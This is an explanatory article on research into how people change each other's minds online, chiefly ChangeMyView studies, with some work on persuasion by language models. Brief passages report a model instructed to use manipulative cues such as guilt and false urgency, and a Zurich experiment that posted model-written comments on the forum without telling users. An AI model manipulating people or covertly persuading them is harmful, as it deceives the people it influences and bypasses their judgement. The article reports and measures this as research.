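# How people change each other's minds online, and what that research shows about persuasion by language models

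## What persuasion is and how opinion change is measured

Research on online persuasion studies how people change one another's minds in writing on the internet. Since the 2010s, much of it has drawn on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where one person, the original poster, states a view and invites other users, the challengers, to argue against it. Users mark a comment that changed their view with a delta (Δ), so researchers can compare arguments that worked with arguments that did not. More recent research covers language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Researchers want to know whether a model can change people's minds, by how much, and by what means. The answers depend heavily on what a researcher counts as persuasion and how they measure it.

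### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does through messages they are free to reject. The philosopher Robin McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts a standard definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe and sets out its conditions. The attempt must be intentional, and it must succeed, since someone who argues and fails has only tried to persuade. Attitudes must move in the direction the persuader wanted, and the other person must have real freedom to refuse.

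Suppose a woman writes on a town's web forum that street parking should stay free. A neighbour attempts to persuade her by replying with figures on how long drivers circle the block looking for a space and asking her to reconsider. Another user poses as a shopkeeper whose sales rose after a nearby town began charging for parking. This is manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A third user threatens to publish her home address unless she withdraws the post. This is coercion, and she may delete the post without changing her mind. The council's website, which lists the current charges, only provides information, even if a reader changes his mind after seeing the list.

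The line between persuasion and information is less firm than it looks in the example, because someone chooses which facts to present. McKenna describes a historian who writes in a neutral tone but reports only the facts that flatter a favoured cause. Such a history can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book then in draft, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) defines persuasion as the causal effect of information on attitudes, regardless of intent. This definition is convenient for experimenters, who can measure an effect without knowing what the writer of the message intended.

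Writers on AI also disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or its opposite. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also uses this broad sense, but notes that other authors reserve the word for rational persuasion. Simon (2026) uses the narrower sense in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, where persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation deceives them. Researchers who use the broad sense may therefore count a change of opinion caused by a false claim as persuasion.

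No one has found a test that identifies manipulation in every case. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2026, sets out three main accounts. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden. This covers deception and sly framing but misses nagging and guilt trips, which people also call manipulative even though everyone notices them. Widening the account to include all non-rational influence would also count graphic smoking warnings and dressing well for an interview as manipulation. The second account treats manipulation as trickery, and also misses nagging. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, though most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation works this way. In practice, manipulation and rational persuasion can mix. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound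 evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

A shift on an opinion scale does not show whether good reasons or tricks produced it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants, which measured separately how often a model tried to manipulate people and how much it influenced them. A second language model searched the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the studies on public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the model had instructions to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when its instructions gave it only a hidden goal. Yet in those studies the share of participants who changed their beliefs did not differ significantly between the two versions.

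### Theories of attitude change

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1986, describes two routes to a changed attitude. People with the motive and the opportunity to think weigh the merits of the argument, while people who lack either rely on a surface cue, such as which party backs the policy. McKenna lists conditions that favour careful thought: the reader cares about the issue, expects to have to justify an opinion, already feels torn and has time to spare. Someone who posts a view on ChangeMyView and waits for replies probably meets several of these conditions, while someone who scrolls past an advert meets few. But the text of a message does not show which route its reader took. As McKenna points out, a reader may accept an argument full of evidence simply because the conclusion suits her politics.

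That possibility is the starting point of the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people reason towards a goal. The goal may be to be accurate or to reach a conclusion they already favour, and psychologists call the second a directional motive. *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, a study of political ideology and legal precedent, summarises the habits that researchers ascribe to directional motives: people seek out information that suits their views, rate arguments that suit their views as stronger, and can grow more extreme after reading balanced arguments. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), many scholars drew from this the bleak prediction that contrary evidence may strengthen the beliefs it contradicts (the backfire effect).

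The rival view holds that people update on evidence. They start with a belief of some strength and shift it towards whatever the new information supports. Bayes' rule is the exact version. For a claim A and a piece of evidence B,

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B \mid A)\,P(A) + P(B \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}$$

where P(A) is the belief before the evidence and P(A | B) the belief after it. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Coppock imagines a climate sceptic who gives climate change a 1% chance of being real and who thinks scientists would report warming almost regardless: with probability 0.99 if it is real and 0.98 if it is not. After reading such a report the sceptic's belief rises from 1% to 1.01%. Had the sceptic thought the report only half as likely in a world without climate change, the same rule would have roughly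 doubled the belief, to about 2%.

A person can follow Bayes' rule and still barely change their mind. Coppock concludes that the rule does not deserve its reputation as a standard of good sense, because it places no limit on how odd someone's assumptions about the evidence may be. This makes it hard to prove that someone's reasoning is motivated. *Reasoning about climate change* argues that a reader who is unsure of a source can rationally decide that the source is unreliable rather than that most of what she knows is wrong. Researchers who want to detect political motives must first account for what people already believed.

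Experiments are better at establishing which way people move. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave an op-ed supporting a flat tax to a random part of a sample of about 1,000 Americans, and repeated the experiment with people who work in and around policymaking. Democrats and Republicans began more than a point apart on a seven-point scale in the first sample, and about two and a half points apart in the second. In both samples, supporters of each party moved towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock concludes from a series of such experiments that nearly everyone moves at least slightly in the direction of the information. This counts against the bleak forecast, but it does not show that people are Bayesians. Coppock acknowledges that his experiments show whether information changes attitudes, but not how.

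### Four records of a changed mind

Whether an argument appears to persuade someone depends on which question the researcher asks. In a thought experiment by Coppock, a progressive hears her uncle argue at Thanksgiving dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. Compared with a dinner he misses, her support for the wall is 1 instead of 2 on a scale that runs to 100, her support for other border spending is 25 instead of 20, and her liking for her uncle is 8 instead of 90. A researcher who asked only about the uncle would conclude that the dinner had gone very badly for him, and would miss that he had increased her support for other border spending.

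The outcome closest to ordinary life is an acknowledged change of view. The standard example is the delta on ChangeMyView, which users award to a comment they say changed their mind, without being prompted by a researcher. A delta does not show how much someone's view changed, and counting deltas misses people who changed their minds silently or a week later. Some users may also award deltas out of courtesy or withhold them out of pride.

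Organisers of formal debates often poll the audience before and after, and the side that gained more votes wins. This measures changes among listeners, which a count of deltas leaves out. But the totals can hide most of those changes. If 20 of 100 listeners switch from for to against and another 20 switch the other way, the totals stay the same although 40 people changed their minds. A vote also doesn't record when a listener goes from certain to doubtful without changing sides, and a listener who wants a friend's side to win can misreport her first vote.

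Experimenters usually ask participants to rate their opinion before and after a message. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, and then rated the topic again. Ratings can detect small shifts, and attitude change measured this way is the most common measure in the experiments on AI. But moving a slider commits participants to nothing, and some guess what the researcher hopes to see and answer accordingly. A rating taken minutes after the message also doesn't show whether the change lasts. Coppock estimates that a third to a half of the original effect remains after ten days.

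Behaviour is the most demanding measure of persuasion. In their policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition and whether they would give part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds to a campaigning non-profit. The non-profits were fictitious, as the team explained afterwards. The model increased willingness to sign compared with the control condition, but had no detectable effect on donations. In the health studies, people's ratings shifted, but their willingness to consult an adviser or pay for a trial of a food supplement did not detectably differ. Donations are also an imperfect measure of opinion, since people give for reasons other than conviction, and someone who has been persuaded may still want to keep the money.

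### Control groups and chance

In an invented example, two groups of people rate their support for a policy at 48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group reads an argument for the policy and ends at 55. The other, the control group, reads an article about gardening and ends at 50. The control group's support may have risen because that day's news favoured the policy, or because answering the question once made people think about it. If the study recruited opponents of the policy, it also caught some of them on an unusually hostile day, and their support would rise afterwards whatever they read. All of this applies to both groups, so the effect of the argument is the difference between their final averages, which is 5 points.

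The comparison works only if the two groups were alike to begin with. If people choose whether to read the argument, the readers may be more curious or less committed, and might have changed their opinions anyway. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who take part differ from those who do not. Observational studies, in which researchers study what people do without assigning them to conditions, always have to account for it. ChangeMyView is an obvious case, because its posters have asked strangers to argue with them. A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Selection effects can still arise if more people drop out of one group than the other.

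Most of these experiments recruit paid volunteers online, and randomisation does not make those volunteers typical of other people. Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies in Britain, the United States and India, and found significant differences in outcomes in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards with facts that favoured one side, so their results show how a conversation with a model compares with reading one-sided facts. The model would probably look stronger against a control group that read nothing relevant. In the health studies, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards.

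A final problem is that researchers who run many tests can choose which results to report. Akbulut and colleagues ran eight statistical tests in each of three domains. If nothing had any effect and the 24 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck is about 71%. The team corrected for this. Researchers can also preregister a study, which means publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses before they see the data. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, predicted in advance that people would judge less accurately when a model argued more persuasively for its answer. They found no significant change in accuracy among 320 participants, reported that the prediction had failed, and labelled the analyses they thought of later as exploratory.

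### Reading an effect size

In the invented experiment, the control group ends at 50 and the treated group at 55. Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average, is 25. The effect size is then 5 points, or 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. Expressing it in standard deviations lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. An effect size doesn't show how precise the estimate is, which depends partly on the number of participants. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points, and with 50 in each it runs from about −5 to 15, a range that includes no effect.

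Many reports instead give the share of people on one side of the midpoint, which depends on where people stood beforehand. The table shows three invented audiences. In each, the control group averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 25, and the message moves everyone up by 5 points. The odds in the last column are the share of people above 50 divided by the share at or below 50.

| Ratings in the control group | Above 50, control | Above 50, treated | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
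|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 25, half at 75 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1 |
| Bell-shaped around 50 | 50% | 58% | 8 points | 1.4 |
| 60% at 48, 20% at 14, 20% at 92 | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 16 |

The same shift in attitude can appear as no change or as a very large one. Akbulut and colleagues count a "belief flip" when someone crosses 50 towards the model's side, so a participant who moves from 49 to 51 counts but one who moves from 5 to 45 does not. They report the result as an odds ratio.

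If opinions follow a bell curve, a change in the percentage of people who agree can be roughly converted into standard deviations or points on a scale. Yale Alumni Magazine described op-ed experiments by Coppock in which about 65% of readers would agree with a position if half the control group did. That difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Coppock's own figure for a typical message is much lower, about 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. For conversations with language models, Simon reports an average shift of around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale in a British study of more than 42,000 people.

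## Debates on ChangeMyView: which arguments changed the poster's mind

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, founded ChangeMyView in January 2013, at age 17. His friends all held much the same opinions, and he wondered where people could easily find different ones. By March 2023 the forum had over 3 million users, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

### Rules, moderators and deltas

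Posters on ChangeMyView must hold the view they post, explain it in at least 500 characters, show that they are open to changing it, and be ready to talk within three hours of posting. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) lists five rules for challengers. A direct reply to the post must dispute at least one aspect of the view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. Users may not insult one another or accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their mind. Moderators also remove comments that consist only of a joke or a link.

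Koshy and colleagues counted 19 volunteer moderators for a forum that received 441,000 comments in less than three months of 2021, or more than 5,000 a day. Users who break the rules get a three-day ban, and repeat offenders may be banned permanently, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019).

The remaining rule is that any user whose view has changed, whether or not they wrote the original post, should reply with a delta to the comment that changed it and explain what changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and updates a leaderboard, and each user's total appears next to their name. Deltas given sarcastically, as a joke or only to express strong approval count as abuse.

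Some of ChangeMyView's moderators saw early on that its debates could be useful to researchers. *change my view* (Caplan, 2015) includes a letter from one moderator, who had read the economist's complaints about the lack of research on debating tactics and pointed him to the forum's record of thousands of debates. Other debate sites, such as Debate.org and CreateDebate, also had plenty of arguments, but they lacked ChangeMyView's combination of features. Several challengers try to change the same person's mind about the same statement, so a researcher can hold the person and the topic constant. The posters themselves say whether their minds were changed, and by which comment. They also say in advance that they are open to persuasion, so there are enough successes to study.

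### When challengers succeeded

The study that made most use of these features is *Winning Arguments* (2016), by Tan, Niculae and two other computer scientists at Cornell University. They collected the discussions that users started between January 2013 and August 2015. Their main data set, which ends in early May 2015, holds 18,363 discussion trees (an original post and all the replies beneath it), with 1.1 million posts and replies by almost 70,000 people. Because some patterns in any large data set are accidental, they set aside another 2,263 trees from the following months to check whether the patterns they found also held in debates they had not searched. Other researchers still use the collection, including for *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments.

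Tan and colleagues counted only deltas from the original poster. In discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster, about 30% of posters awarded a delta. Individual replies succeed much less often. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) covers 5.8 million replies on the forum, of which roughly 1% won a delta from someone, not necessarily the original poster.

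Challengers who arrived early did better. In discussions where at least ten people took part, the first two challengers were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The advantage remained when Tan and colleagues looked only at first-time commenters, so practised users getting there first doesn't fully explain it. This doesn't show that speed itself is persuasive. Early challengers can raise the obvious objections first, and a poster who has already answered nine people may have little patience left for the tenth.

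The team also counted how many replies a challenger made in an exchange with the poster alone. Challengers who went back and forth a little were more likely to earn a delta than those who commented once, but the chance then fell sharply. Only about one challenger in 3,000 succeeded at five replies, and none of the 129 who made six or more did. Those 129 failures are weak evidence by themselves, because if each challenger had a 1% chance, all 129 would still fail about 27% of the time. The figure for five replies is much stronger evidence. A satisfied poster often stops arguing, so the exchanges that reach a sixth reply are largely those in which earlier attempts had already failed. The drop therefore doesn't show that long arguments make posters stubborn.

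Posters were more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them, though each additional challenger raised the chance by less. Some of this flattening would occur even if every challenger had the same independent chance of success. If that chance were 2%, the chance of at least one success would be 18% with ten challengers, 33% with twenty and 55% with forty.

A larger group of challengers might be more persuasive because of its size alone, or because it brings more kinds of argument. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues looked at the threads beneath single opening replies, where people mostly discuss the same argument, and compared threads of the same length, from two to four replies. Posters changed their minds more often in threads with one challenger than in threads with several. This is evidence against the idea that the number of challengers alone persuades,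 unless the opening replies that drew several challengers were already weaker.

Frequent challengers also won deltas at a higher rate than occasional ones, but probably not because they had practised. Tan and colleagues took users who had tried to change at least 16 views and split each person's attempts into four periods, and the success rate did not rise from the first period to the last. Perhaps good arguers stay on the forum longer. Or users may improve with practice, but Tan and colleagues suggest that experienced users may take on harder posts, which would hide the improvement.

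### Two replies to the same post

Challengers have little control over how many people join a discussion, but they can choose how to word their replies. Tan and colleagues studied wording by pairing each line of argument that won a delta with one that failed under the same post. A line of argument is a challenger's opening reply and any later replies by that person in the same exchange. A computer program then had to pick which of the two had won the delta, and random guessing would be right half the time.

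In one pair, the poster thought people should be free to drive at any speed unless they were reckless. One challenger sent a numbered list of problems, such as who decides what counts as reckless and how courts and insurers would assign blame after an accident. The other won the delta with a longer reply, asking the poster to imagine a driver who wants to go 35 miles an hour sharing a lane with one who wants to go 65.

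The two replies in a pair had to resemble each other in subject. Otherwise the program might learn that economic arguments beat moral ones, say, when the team wanted to know which ways of putting an argument work. For each winner they therefore chose the unsuccessful reply with the most similar vocabulary, as measured by Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two opening replies, excluding function words such as "the" and "because". The fraction is the number of these words that occur in both replies divided by the number that occur in either. It is 0 if the replies have none of these words in common and 1 if they use exactly the same ones.

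Next, the team compared each reply with the original post. One of their measures is the reply fraction, the share of the reply's different words that also occur in the post. If A is the set of words in the reply and O the set of words in the post, then

$$\text{reply fraction} = \frac{|A \cap O|}{|A|}$$

Suppose someone posts, "Street parking should be free because fees hurt the shops." Removing the function words leaves six content words: street, parking, free, fees, hurt and shops. One challenger replies, "Parking fees protect the shops because free parking fills the street." Another replies, "Parking fees protect the shops because commuters leave by noon and buyers find spaces."

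The first reply has seven different content words and the second has ten. They share four (parking, fees, protect and shops) and use 13 in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/13, or about 0.31. Five of the seven words in the first reply occur in the post, so its reply fraction is 5/7, or about 0.71. The second reply's fraction is 3/10, or 0.30, because the commuters, the buyers and the time of day are not in the post.

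Real replies in the study were much longer. Tan and colleagues dropped pairs if either opening reply had fewer than 50 words, mainly to exclude clarifying questions. They also required at least ten challengers, and at least three failed lines of argument before the poster's last reply, so that the poster had probably seen enough competing arguments. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 from later months for testing.

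### What the winning replies had in common

The best single predictor was the reply fraction. In successful replies, a smaller share of the content words came from the post, even though the team had chosen each pair of replies for its similar vocabulary. Successful replies shared more content words with the post in total because they tended to be longer. Tan and colleagues suggest that new content words can signal new information or a new perspective. In the parking example, the second reply would be more likely to succeed.

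They also report that successful replies resembled the post more closely in function words, which may be a sign that people adapt their style to one another. This evidence is weaker because it depends on the measure. Successful replies used more of the post's function words, but a smaller share of their own function words came from the post. A long reply will contain most of the common function words whatever its author's style, so the apparent match may be a by-product of length.

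Successful replies were longer, which complicates most of these comparisons because a longer reply has room for more links, examples and words of every kind. A program given only the word counts picked the winner 60% of the time from the opening replies and 66% of the time from the full lines of argument. To check which features mattered beyond length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and repeated the comparison. The table shows how winning replies differed from losing ones before and after the cut.

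| Feature of the opening reply | Whole replies | Replies of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its content words found in the post | Lower | Lower |
| Number of function words shared with the post | Higher | Lower |
| Number of links | Higher | Higher |
| Emotional intensity of the words | Lower | Lower |
| Share of words that are "the" | Higher | Higher |
| Number of positive words | Higher | Lower |
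| Number of hedges, such as "it could be the case" | Higher | No significant difference |

If a feature still distinguishes winning replies after the replies are shortened, length alone can't explain the difference. But as the team points out, a feature that no longer distinguishes them may still have mattered in the full text, because cutting a reply can remove its best part. Hedges, for example, might soften an argument and make it easier to accept, or they might be more numerous in winning replies only because those replies have more words.

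The result for links held up under the check, and *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* likewise found that the most successful persuaders wrote longer comments and cited more outside evidence than equally active users. This doesn't show whether posters read the evidence, since a link may also impress people who never open it.

Winning replies used calmer language, but the difference was very small. The team scored every content word for emotional intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, with "librarian" near the calm end and "terrorism" near the other, and averaged the scores. When they divided the opening replies into quarters, the averages for winners and losers all lay between roughly 0.396 and 0.402. A difference this small can be statistically significant with thousands of pairs, but a poster is unlikely to notice it. Winning replies also had more paragraphs,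 italics and bullet points, while quoting the poster's own words did not seem to help in an opening reply.

To see how well these features together predict success, Tan and colleagues trained programs on the earlier pairs and tested them once on the 807 later ones. Guessing would pick the winning reply in about half the pairs. A "bag of words" program, which counts the words in each reply and ignores their order and the original post, picked it in 59.6%. A program that used only the features comparing reply and post reached 65.1%, and it did almost as well on the replies of equal length. Adding the features of style, such as links and calm wording, improved the result very little.

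So comparing a reply with the post it answers gives information that the reply alone does not. Still, when given two replies, exactly one of which had changed the poster's mind, the better program picked the wrong one about a third of the time. Finding the rare successful replies among all those on the forum would be far harder.

### Which posters could be moved

Success may also depend on the poster. Tan and colleagues asked whether one could predict from the original post alone whether its writer would change their mind. In a small trial, people shown two posts did no better than chance at picking the writer who had later awarded a delta.

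A program did slightly better. The team used only discussions in which at least ten challengers had tried and the poster had replied at least once, so that a view would not look resistant just because nobody had tried to change it. This left 10,743 posts for training and 1,529 for testing. The team also removed edits and any post containing the word "changed", since posters sometimes edit their posts to announce the outcome.

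Because about 70% of posters in busy discussions did not change their minds, a program could be right about 70% of the time by always answering "no". The team therefore used AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post whose writer awarded a delta than to a randomly chosen post whose writer did not. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.54.

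Some differences between the posts were still statistically significant. Posters who later changed their minds wrote "I" and "me" more often and "we" less often, and used more paragraphs and calmer words. "Help" and "please" were more typical of their posts, while "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were more typical of posters who did not change their minds. Tan and colleagues connect the use of "I" with psychological research showing that people became more open to evidence after affirming their own worth, but they also cite work that links the same pronouns to less openness. Predictions based on the posts had an AUC of 0.54, too close to chance (0.5) to help a challenger decide whom to argue with.

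### What a delta records

Everything above treats a delta as a changed mind, but under the forum's rule, quoted in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), users should award one if their view has changed "in some way". Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish posters who abandon their view, posters who modify it and posters who concede a good point without really changing their mind. All three groups may award deltas, so counting deltas doesn't separate them.

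Small concessions are easy to find. The Next Web describes a poster who wanted hospitals to admit overweight people by force, as they do some people with anorexia. A challenger answered that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate dangers such as heart failure, and would do the same for an obese patient in immediate danger. The poster awarded a delta and said this addressed "a small part" of what they had been thinking. Malone (2017) reported another case for American public radio, in which Liz Weeks defended giving cash as a present. Thirty-five pages of argument about the purpose of gifts did not persuade her. Then someone accepted her account of that purpose and pointed out that people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. She called it a very good point and awarded a delta, but she could accept the point and still think cash is usually the best present.

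The rules may encourage challengers to dispute details. A reply needs to dispute only one aspect of the view, and a delta for a minor correction adds as much to a user's total as a delta for a complete reversal. The LessWrong post *how to not earn a delta change my view* raises a related doubt about the finding that longer and better organised posts attract more deltas. Their writers may have changed their minds only on a minor point. A long post has more places where it can be wrong. The same doubt could apply to the best predictor in the study by Tan and colleagues. A challenger who brings up a side issue that the poster had overlooked will use words that are not in the post, and may earn a delta for the side issue without changing the poster's main view.

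Later studies using the forum's data have sometimes set a stricter standard for what counts as a changed mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict deltas, instructs them to count only a total shift or a substantial adjustment of the poster's view. A model that follows those instructions could correctly judge that a poster's view had barely changed and still be marked wrong because the poster awarded a delta.

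Some people may give deltas out of courtesy. Among the comments that moderators removed, Koshy and colleagues found one whose writer gave a delta because the other person at least understood "why I feel what I feel". People must explain why they give a delta, which lets moderators catch such cases, but reports of misused deltas were fairly uncommon and rarely led to removal. Misuse may be rare, or few people may bother to report it. Freeborn and colleagues found that deltas were more likely after replies that made concessions or showed empathy. Such replies may persuade posters, or they may make posters more willing to give a delta out of courtesy.

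Posters sometimes give deltas too easily, but Freeborn and colleagues think that deltas almost certainly understate small changes of belief, since a poster who becomes a little less sure can record it only by claiming a change of view. Nobody has measured which error is more common.

Posters on the forum are also unusual because they asked for an argument. About 70% of them concede nothing in a busy discussion, so people who never asked for an argument are probably even harder to persuade. Freeborn and colleagues add that the forum attracts people who are fluent in English and like to debate in good faith, and that divisive political topics are under-represented. Moderation also narrows the range of arguments. Moderators remove hostile comments, so we can learn little from the remaining ones about how well insults work. Moderators' decisions also differ from what other users would choose.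 In a survey of 798 users by Koshy and colleagues, the correlation between users' opinions and the moderators' decisions was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule.

Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of the features they found causes persuasion. Pairing two replies to the same post holds the poster and topic constant, but different people wrote the replies. Someone who knows a lot about traffic law will probably write more, cite more sources and raise points the poster had not mentioned. If that person's knowledge earns the delta, length and links will correlate with success without causing it, and a less knowledgeable challenger will gain nothing by padding a reply and adding links. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to assign readers to versions. Researchers at the University of Zurich later ran an experiment on the forum itself, posting comments written by language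 models without telling the users.

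## Other online debates: the part played by listener, speaker and argument

Whether a reply changes someone's mind can depend on its reader and writer as well as its content. Tan and colleagues held the reader constant, but not the writer. Other researchers have looked more closely at readers' beliefs, writers' reputations and the parts of an argument, on ChangeMyView and elsewhere. In nearly all of this work, people chose what to argue about and with whom.

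### How voters' beliefs decide a debate

On the website Debate.org, two users argued opposite sides of a question in writing and other users voted on the result. Many voters also stated their political and religious views on their profiles. Durmus and Cardie (2018) used these stated views to test whether the voters' beliefs or the debaters' language better predicted who won, and concluded that beliefs mattered more. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) cites their work among several studies showing that an audience's characteristics and beliefs matter.

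Suppose that in a debate about prayer in state schools, 80% of religious voters and 20% of other voters choose the debater who supports prayer. If 60 of 100 voters are religious, she gets 56 votes and wins. If 40 are religious, she gets 44 and loses with the same arguments.

Researchers who look only at language can mistake the effect of the audience's beliefs for the effect of the words. If supporters of school prayer often quote scripture, and debates on the subject attract mostly religious voters, a program will associate quoting scripture with winning, even if the quotations persuaded nobody.

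A vote by itself also doesn't show whether the voter changed her mind, since she may have agreed with that side from the start. Most votes could therefore follow voters' existing beliefs even if debates move supporters of both parties in the same direction, as op-eds did in Coppock's experiments. And voters choose which debates to vote on, so some of the apparent influence of belief may come from people turning up to support their side.

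*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants did not pick the debates they read. The researchers first recorded participants' personality traits and their beliefs about political issues. They then had them read factual or emotional exchanges from the debate site 4forums.com, and compared the resulting changes of belief with those that followed balanced summaries.

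*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) points out that researchers have studied debaters' own beliefs much less. People who choose their own topics probably pick ones they care about and know well, so it is hard to tell whether sincerity or knowledge helps them. Some people are also better at debating. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* reports that estimating a debater's skill from the text of earlier debates also helps predict who will convince the audience.

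### Reputation or skill

Before reading a reply on ChangeMyView, a poster can see how many deltas the challenger has. Users with many deltas might persuade more posters because the number impresses them, or because these users still have the skill that earned them the deltas. Emaad Manzoor and three colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Influence via Ethos* (2020), using more than a million debates from seven years.

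They used an instrumental variable, something that affects the supposed cause (here, reputation) but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was the position at which a challenger had usually replied in earlier debates. Early replies succeed more often, so of two equally good challengers, the one who happened to reply earlier in past debates will have more deltas today. If that challenger also persuades more posters today, the displayed delta count is probably the reason.

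With invented numbers, suppose that challengers who used to arrive early now average 30 deltas and those who used to arrive late average 10, and that they persuade 5.3% and 3.5% of posters. The estimated effect of one delta is

$$\frac{5.3 - 3.5}{30 - 10} = 0.09$$

percentage points, or 0.9 points for ten deltas.

The calculation works only if past position affects reputation, which the team could check. Their F-statistic, which measures how strongly the two are related, was above 3,000, and economists usually worry when it falls below about 10. Past position must also have no other link to success today. Data alone can't establish that, so researchers have to argue for it from what they know about the site. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) does this when it applies the same method to reputation and votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

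In a talk on *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor (2021) listed the other confounders the team tried to control for. Someone who used to reply early may still do so, so the team controlled for the challenger's position in the current discussion. Some users may choose posters who are easier to persuade, so the team compared challengers under the same post. They measured skill as the share of earlier posters whom the challenger had persuaded. A motivated user might also arrive early and write better replies, so the team had to control for the text as well.

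Text is difficult to hold constant because no two replies are the same. The team used double machine learning, training neural networks to predict from a reply's text whether it would succeed, how many deltas its author had, and how early the author had usually arrived. Then they looked only at the differences between the predictions and the actual values. If authors with more deltas than predicted also succeed more often than predicted, the quality of the writing can't explain the connection.

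In the version Manzoor presented, ten more deltas raised the chance of persuading the poster by 0.91 percentage points, from an average of about 3.5% to about 4.4%. This is a relative increase of 26%. The 2020 preprint and the published version of *Influence via Ethos* both give 31%.

Challengers with more deltas may succeed because of practice rather than reputation. The team measured skill by the share of posters a challenger had persuaded, and reputation is roughly the number persuaded. If two challengers have the same share but different numbers, the one with more deltas must have taken part in more debates. Tan and colleagues found that frequent challengers did not improve over time, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

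### An experiment that hid the deltas

Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022), in *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, examined reputation with a randomised experiment. From late December 2020 to early March 2021, they hid the delta totals of half of 19,965 challengers, with the moderators' consent but without asking the users. These challengers looked like people who had never earned a delta. A forum program restored the total whenever a user won another delta, so the team ran its own program every minute to remove it again.

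Most challengers had only a few deltas, so to make sure both halves included people with high totals, the team divided the challengers into seven bands by total and randomly chose half of each band. The table shows how hiding the total changed the share of posters whom challengers persuaded.

| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Effect of hiding the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 18,892 | −0.1 points (not significant) |
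| 10 to 39 | 844 | +1.2 points |
| 40 or more | 229 | −2.3 points |
| All | 19,965 | −0.1 points (not significant) |

Hiding the totals made no detectable difference overall. Challengers with 10 to 39 deltas did 84% better when their totals were hidden than similar users whose totals stayed visible, while those with 40 or more did 41% worse. Showing a high total therefore seems to help a challenger, but showing a moderate one seems to be worse than showing none.

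The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The researchers drew the boundaries between the three groups after looking at the averages for the seven bands. Within individual bands, hiding the total made a significant difference only for users with 10 to 19 deltas (p = 0.036) and for those with 100 or more (p = 0.019). Neither result would remain significant after a common correction for running seven tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.007.

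The experiment also seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which extra deltas helped on average, but the two made different comparisons. The earlier study compared having more deltas with having fewer, while the experiment compared showing a total with showing none. The two also give different weight to the most active users. The 229 challengers with 40 or more deltas were about 1% of the people in the experiment but accounted for about 26% of the posts challenged, so they count for far more in a study of debates than in one that counts each challenger once.

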